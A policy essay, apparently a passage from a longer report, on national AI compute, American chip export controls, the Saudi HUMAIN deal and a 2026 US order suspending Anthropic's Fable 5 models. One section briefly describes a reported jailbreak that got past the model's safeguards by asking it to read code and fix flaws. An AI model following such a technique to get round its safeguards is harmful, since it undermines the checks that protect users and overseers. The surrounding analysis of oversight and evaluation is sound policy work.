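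Strier and the safety researchers both want universities to have more compute. In their Atlantic Council essay, Strier and Mishra suggested that governments might need to set up "national research clouds" to reduce the compute divide. A year later, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), including Clark, submitted *Future of compute review* to the British government, which was reviewing its computing needs. They asked it to give academics more compute, especially those working on beneficial uses of AI and on its safety and security. They argued that the groups with large-scale compute determine which interests shape AI, and that better-equipped academics could hold commercial developers to account. They also asked the government to monitor and govern how people use compute, which Strier and Mishra had not proposed.

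The review's final report recommended a public AI Research Resource. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) welcomed this but called the report a missed opportunity because it spent only a short paragraph on the risks of compute-intensive AI and made no recommendations about them. They proposed tiered access to the new resource. Applicants for large amounts of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review, while small users would face no extra requirements. In *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) had already recommended extra review for large users, four months before the OECD approved its blueprint.

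Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted companies to report very large training runs, perhaps beginning with a voluntary pilot. They wanted cloud providers to check their biggest customers, including for the risk that the computing would aid human rights abuses.

In their last proposal, they question whether more hardware is always the remedy. One purpose of public compute is to let academics scrutinise the most advanced models, and a government could achieve this more directly by arranging access to models that companies have already trained. This is a good point, since a university can test a chatbot for dangerous abilities without building a rival to it. But one of the five signatories worked at OpenAI, which sells such access, and researchers who depend on a company for access can work only as long as the company lets them.

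A system of tiers would achieve more on a large machine than on a small one. Adastra2, which France added to a national supercomputer in 2024, has 112 AMD accelerators, about a ninth as many chips as Scaleway's cluster. Nobody could train a frontier model on it in a reasonable time, so a safety review of its largest users would create paperwork with little safety benefit. The case for review is much stronger for a public cluster with tens of thousands of chips.

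The access terms CNAS records for current projects mostly concern who may use the machine. Academic and industry researchers can apply for time on Adastra2 through France's national allocation system. Spain's planned 1HealthAI centre will serve companies and research centres in fields such as genomics and sustainable farming. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative is for universities and researchers, and has not yet published detailed rules on allocation or pricing. CNAS found no detailed access rules for the Abu Dhabi cloud. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. CNAS lists no safety review for any of these projects, but its entries are short and allocation committees may require more than it records, so this is only weak evidence that the programmes don't require one.

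The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 presented compute as a platform for "innovation, growth and opportunity", which is close to how Strier describes it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied public compute programmes, recommended an environmental condition for their users and suppliers.

### Three complaints about concentration

People who call compute too concentrated may mean that few countries hold it, that few companies supply it, or that a few developers or governments could gain too much power from it. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

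Strier complains that few countries hold compute, and ExecutiveBiz quotes him as saying this made AI "a matter of sovereignty". CNAS puts the combined share of the United States and China at 90 per cent, which supports his general point better than his own count of 34 countries. Sastry and colleagues share the concern about access, but the same concentration makes oversight easier, since rules in two countries would cover most of the hardware.

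Governments have responded mainly by building infrastructure. CNAS tracks 185 sovereign AI projects, which governments back with substantial public money and tie to national strategic interests. Of these, 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But the ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix money already spent with plans that may never happen, but they suggest that sovereign AI is adding a few well-funded countries to the group with large amounts of compute, while most others stay far behind.

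Since moving to AMD, Strier has also complained that few companies supply the chips. AMD's *Open Ecosystems* (2025) likewise recommends silicon diversity as part of the best path to digital sovereignty. The cloud market is concentrated too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds of the world's cloud compute. Sastry and colleagues argued that having few suppliers is partly an advantage for regulators.

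Safety and governance researchers make the complaint about power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in partnership with companies. The paper argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or a single state. The project would put even more compute in one place, but several governments would share control.

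Strier has not made this complaint in the writings and speeches described here. His and Mishra's remark about who dominates AI research comes closest, but it is about who gets to take part, and his remedy could make abuses of power easier. For example, an authoritarian government that builds a national supercomputer gives its country compute it lacked, but also gains a better tool for surveillance.

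### Do national projects reduce dependence?

NVIDIA supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of all tracked projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, or about half of the total. The real share is probably higher. Spain's 1HealthAI, for example, names only Spanish and EU partners but has not said who will supply its accelerators, and the supplier is unlikely to be Spanish. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026, though this could reflect less disclosure as well as more local building.

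*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI while it runs, uses three levels of compute sovereignty distinguished in earlier research: where the machines are, the nationality of the company that runs them, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips.

| Project | Location | Operator | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | Oracle (US) | NVIDIA (US) |
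| Scaleway's cluster | France | Scaleway (France) | NVIDIA (US) |
| Adastra2 | France | CINES, a public computing centre (France) | AMD (US) |

All three are located domestically, two have domestic operators, and none has a domestic chip supplier. Adastra2 also shows the limits of diversifying chip suppliers. Buying from AMD makes France less dependent on NVIDIA, but AMD is also American, as is Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built the system. A country that buys from both chip companies has some protection if one of them raises prices or runs short, but none against a decision by the US government. South Korea has its own AI chip designers, and one of them, Rebellions, belonged to the consortium behind A.X K1, but the consortium still trained the model on NVIDIA chips.

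CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology. This is mostly right, but dependence on a chip supplier is less dangerous in the short run. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, but a chip company cannot normally switch off a cluster it has already sold. If it refuses to sell the next generation, or withholds spare parts and software updates, the owner falls behind over several years. Ownership therefore gives a country time to switch to another supplier, if one is available. The Abu Dhabi cloud has less of this protection because an American company operates it.

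Technology companies also sell sovereignty as a service. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found products that give a country more control over its computing infrastructure, its data and the local running of models. Some of these products determine only where the computing happens. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic lets customers restrict where its model runs, but its own setting currently offers only "us" and "global", so a European customer who wants the model to run in Europe has to use a cloud company's regional service.

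Countries depend on American models as well as American hardware, and in both cases it matters whether the supplier can take the product back. Of the 25 model projects whose starting model CNAS could identify, 14 built on Meta's Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and Meta cannot delete other people's copies. A government that has adapted Llama to its own language can keep using it even if Meta stops releasing new versions.

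Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a country unable to supply itself could also deter foreign providers from cutting it off by threatening to withhold critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres or access to a large market for AI services. It may be able to use such a threat only once, because the providers would then look for other sources and customers.

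## Where they conflict: export controls and the spread of advanced AI

A cloud company cannot cut off a country that owns its data centres, but that country may still need the US government's permission to import more chips. Strier tells every government to expand its compute, while export controls exist to prevent some of them from doing so. This conflict raises the questions of whether one government should be able to deny compute to others and whether AI would be safer if many more countries had large amounts of it. Strier does not take a side on either question in the writings and speeches described earlier.

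### How American chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that need an export licence, and it lists AI chips by performance. The rules still apply after a chip is exported, so a foreign company that bought one legally may need American permission to resell it.

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to sell a chip to China only if it reached two limits. The first was a calculating speed of 4,800, measured by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000. The second was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA therefore made the H800 for Chinese customers. It did AI arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS dropped the data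 limit, which ended sales of the H800, and extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

President Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have applied worldwide. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most others, including India and Poland, would have had a national ceiling, by default about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips up to 2027. Approved companies would have had ways to exceed it, but the US government would still have set the upper limit on most countries' national AI compute plans. NVIDIA, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "misguided". The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule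 and not enforce it.

Two months later the administration set up the American AI exports programme to promote sales abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures, and the government helps those it chooses with loans, faster licences and diplomacy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, doubted that the money could have much influence. The two federal lenders have about $305 billion to lend over six years for projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

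The administration also relaxed its controls on NVIDIA chips for China in 2025, arguing that a shortage would only give Huawei the market (Reiners, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, 2026). In November 2026 it tightened them again, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in a third country. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*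 (2026). It also restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be diverted from there.

The five additions partly conflict with the exports programme. IFP had recommended Brazil and Indonesia as early large partners, and Thailand or the Philippines as smaller ones. Exports to three of those four countries now need licences. This gives buyers a new reason to doubt American supply, although it is not a ban and the programme can speed up a licence.

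The exemption matters even more for Strier's argument, because it favours the weaker form of sovereignty, in which the machines are under local jurisdiction but a foreign company runs them. A buyer headquartered in the United States does not need a licence for the five countries, though the exporter has to report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore put chips in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can.

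### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have had. IFP cites estimates that Chinese manufacturers made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and puts American vendors' output at about 11 million, or 14 to 55 times as many. The American figure is an extrapolation from 2023, and neither total adjusts for chip quality. No one can say what Chinese manufacturers would have produced without the controls, which also cover chip-making equipment.

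The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Reiners describes Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which the 2022 rule had allowed. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb used for South Korea's A.X K1, an amount Scaleway's French cluster could perform in about three months. This is evidence against the idea that chip controls keep good models out of China, but weaker evidence against the idea that they limit how many models China can train and how many people can use those models.

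Smuggling also weakens the controls. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled shipments go unrecorded. US enforcement is also in dispute, with House Democrats seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involves NVIDIA, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore.

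Smuggling and remote rental are evidence that the controls leak, but they also show that the controls have some effect, since buyers wouldn't need smugglers if they could buy the chips openly. The November 2026 rule is too recent to have shown any effect. Because Washington loosened the controls in 2025, China's progress in 2026 is a poor test of what strict controls would do.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, makes the safety case for export controls in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026). He argues that regulating AI at home is hard and that a government will make mistakes that slow its own companies down. A government with a long lead over China can take its time, he says, but one that is roughly level with China has to improvise. This argument depends on the leader using the time to regulate. McGuire complained that the administration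 had no international strategy and was acting "ad hoc".

### AMD and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

AMD's largest sovereign AI project shows how much a buyer depends on American licences. The buyer is HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that data-centre equipment with its MI355X chips was running there and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". AMD, HUMAIN and the networking company Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, and their joint venture aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

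HUMAIN's known export approval is much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips each. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, or 140 if the department was counting modules with two processors. In either case, the extra 250 megawatts alone would need more chips than the approval covers, and the full gigawatt would need at least seven times as many. The approval is measured in computing performance, so newer chips that do more work per watt would use it up with even fewer megawatts. HUMAIN also has other projects to supply, including a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The American Bazaar.

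HUMAIN will therefore need further American approval for most of the plan, unless it already has unannounced approval. AMD's announcement gives no licence terms, but its legal notice lists export rules and licensing requirements among the risks to the plan.

The existing approval came with conditions. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department calls them "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promises to monitor compliance, but does not list them. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe them either. Saudi citizens therefore cannot find out what their national AI company has promised a foreign government. Under the November 2026 rule, which is public, HUMAIN's chips also need a licence if it wants to sell significant compute to a company with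 a Chinese parent, so it has to know who owns its customers. This is the kind of know-your-customer scheme Egan and Heim proposed, except that Washington imposes it on a Saudi company.

AMD presents the project as a route to autonomy. In a company post about its work in the Gulf, AMD wrote that "governments should have flexibility and control", and recommended open software and a choice of suppliers. AMD profits when governments follow this advice. Open software makes it easier to leave NVIDIA, but it doesn't remove the need for an export licence, because AMD's chips require one too. The venture's first customer was Luma AI, an American video start-up that took the first 100 megawatts. The deal makes commercial sense but fits poorly with the aim of sovereign AI.

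The United States also depends on the Gulf states to some extent, because it wants their money and wants them as customers for American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the chip approval as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy". A country with less to offer would have less bargaining power.

### The Fable restriction

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted access to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, then the company's most powerful public model, and its sister model Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

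The order was a private letter notifying one company that a particular export now needed a licence. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to people in California.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws. It also said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic sells the model, so it had an incentive to play the problem down, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's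 account.

The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after eighteen days. It had allowed a few American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 the week before. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

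Other governments mostly saw a threat to their supply of AI. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason to secure Europe's own AI. At the G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi worried about relying on AI that Washington could turn off (Mitchell, 2026, *World Leaders Want American AI — But Fear the Off Switch*). The debate in India included a proposal for a $5 billion annual fund to build domestic AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Stanford FSI observed that the reaction abroad was mainly about American control, though the episode had also drawn attention to AI's dangerous abilities.

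Reiners thought the European fears were overblown. He argued that the government had reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that a White House trying to coerce its allies would be unlikely to start by shutting down one of America's most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But a foreign hospital that relied on Fable would have lost access regardless of motive. Soon afterwards, the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal promise.

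Some people concluded that dangerous models need a point of control. McGuire thought that models this capable required regulation and that export controls were a useful tool, though he criticised the chaos. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because it ran the model on servers it controlled, but no developer can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The order sorted users by nationality, which is a very poor guide to who would misuse a model, and also took the model away from people defending computer systems. McGuire pointed out that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make them reach China.

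The other lesson is that countries need their own capacity. Strier concludes this too, although not from this case in the reported parts of his speech. The Fable episode supports it less directly than it seems to. Anthropic kept the model, so a country with 100,000 chips would have lost Fable at the same moment as a country with none. Domestic compute would have helped only those who had another model to run on it. An open-weight model would do for many uses, and Stanford FSI says many national strategies have yet to choose between "good enough" AI and the frontier. A government that wants a fallback can start with a modest cluster and a downloaded model. To avoid ever needing an American frontier model, it would have to train its own, at far greater cost and, on current hardware, usually with American chips.

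### Would more countries with large compute make AI safer?

The first argument against the spread of advanced AI is that it makes coordination harder. If governments wanted to limit the most dangerous training runs and each insisted on checking the others, the number of relationships to manage would rise from one between two governments to 45 among ten. A shared inspectorate would cut that number, but all ten would have to agree to admit its inspectors. McGuire's hopes for safe development also depend on the leading developers being within American jurisdiction and on good terms with the government, which becomes less likely with each new national champion elsewhere.

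More sites also give thieves more places to steal a frontier model from, and they need to breach only the least secure one. Competition could get worse too. A government that has spent billions on a cluster will want results, and if it is behind, it may shorten safety testing to catch up. This risk depends on the country. A Spanish health-research centre is unlikely to start an arms race, but a programme that seriously threatened the American or Chinese lead might.

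Keeping compute scarce, however, leaves enormous power with whoever has it. In the Fable order, one government decided overnight, on evidence it did not publish, who in the world could use a leading model. That should worry anyone who fears abuse of power, even if the order was well meant. Spreading compute among more states reduces any one state's power over the others, but it may increase each state's power over its own citizens.

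Spreading AI capacity to more countries could also improve scrutiny. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of the organisations that tested Fable's safeguards before its release, though it needed skilled staff and Anthropic's cooperation to do this, not a British frontier model. Countries that can run capable models at home can also more easily keep services running through an outage, a cyberattack or a dispute with a supplier.

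Most of the arguments against spreading compute concern machines big enough to train frontier models, whereas evaluation and resilience mainly need enough to run existing ones. Size therefore matters more than the number of countries. A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. On the same assumptions as for Scaleway, 35,000 of them running for 90 days perform:

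35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is more than 80 times what Scaleway's cluster could do in the same period, and it would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. The approval Washington gave HUMAIN and G42 is therefore large enough for frontier training, however the two companies use it. University clusters like those the OECD described in Thailand and Indonesia are far too small for that.

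A promise to use a big cluster only for inference would need checking, since the same chips can also train models. Even if the promise were kept, some risks would remain. A very large site that only runs models can be dangerous if it runs thousands of copies of a capable hacking model, and IFP expects large amounts of advanced compute to enable new military capabilities.

### Compromises

IFP proposes selling the chips with conditions. Exporters and their partners would submit security plans, certify that no one will use the chips for military or surveillance purposes contrary to American interests, keep the hardware at an approved site, report changes of ownership and let BIS audit them. In places with a history of smuggling or rights abuses, the chips would also need location verification. Small sales would face few restrictions, which is appropriate because a university cluster poses less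 risk than a site like HUMAIN's.

But the conditions mostly protect American security. IFP's list doesn't require the buyer to report a large training run or test the resulting model for dangerous abilities. Both requirements would fit naturally under the audit right, and the buyer's own regulator could receive the same reports, which would make the arrangement less one-sided.

For countries that are not close allies, IFP would rather have American companies run the data centres and rent out the compute. The provider could then check its customers, much as in Egan and Heim's scheme, and cut off anyone who misused the compute. IFP also likes the commercial "stickiness" of this arrangement, meaning that customers come to depend on the American service and find it hard to leave. A government that took Strier's advice against depending on one platform would have good reason to hesitate. IFP's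 answer is to put the data centre inside the customer's country and use confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data during processing, so that the provider need not see it. The provider could still cut off the customer's access.

The United States might instead promise frontier AI to allies that make safety and security commitments, an arrangement Stanford FSI discusses. This would give countries that worry more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophe a practical reward they now lack for adopting safety rules. But allies would have to trust the promise, and one president's promise may not bind the next. The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026 without the access guarantee it wanted most. Middle powers could pool their purchases to bargain for better terms, but Stanford FSI expects them to struggle to act together, and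 Washington might try to divide them by offering separate deals.

The most promising of these ideas for safety, and the cheapest, is IFP's suggestion that exporters supply "sovereign evaluation toolkits", hardware and software that let a government test models itself. The tests would check whether a model helps with biological and chemical weapons, resists jailbreaks and complies with local law. With confidential computing, officials could test a closed model on their own premises without being able to copy it. IFP wants this partly to help sell American AI over Chinese AI, and a government should be wary of relying only on tests that its supplier designed. But it could add its own tests, which in a dispute like the one over Fable would give it independent evidence about whether the jailbreak was serious.
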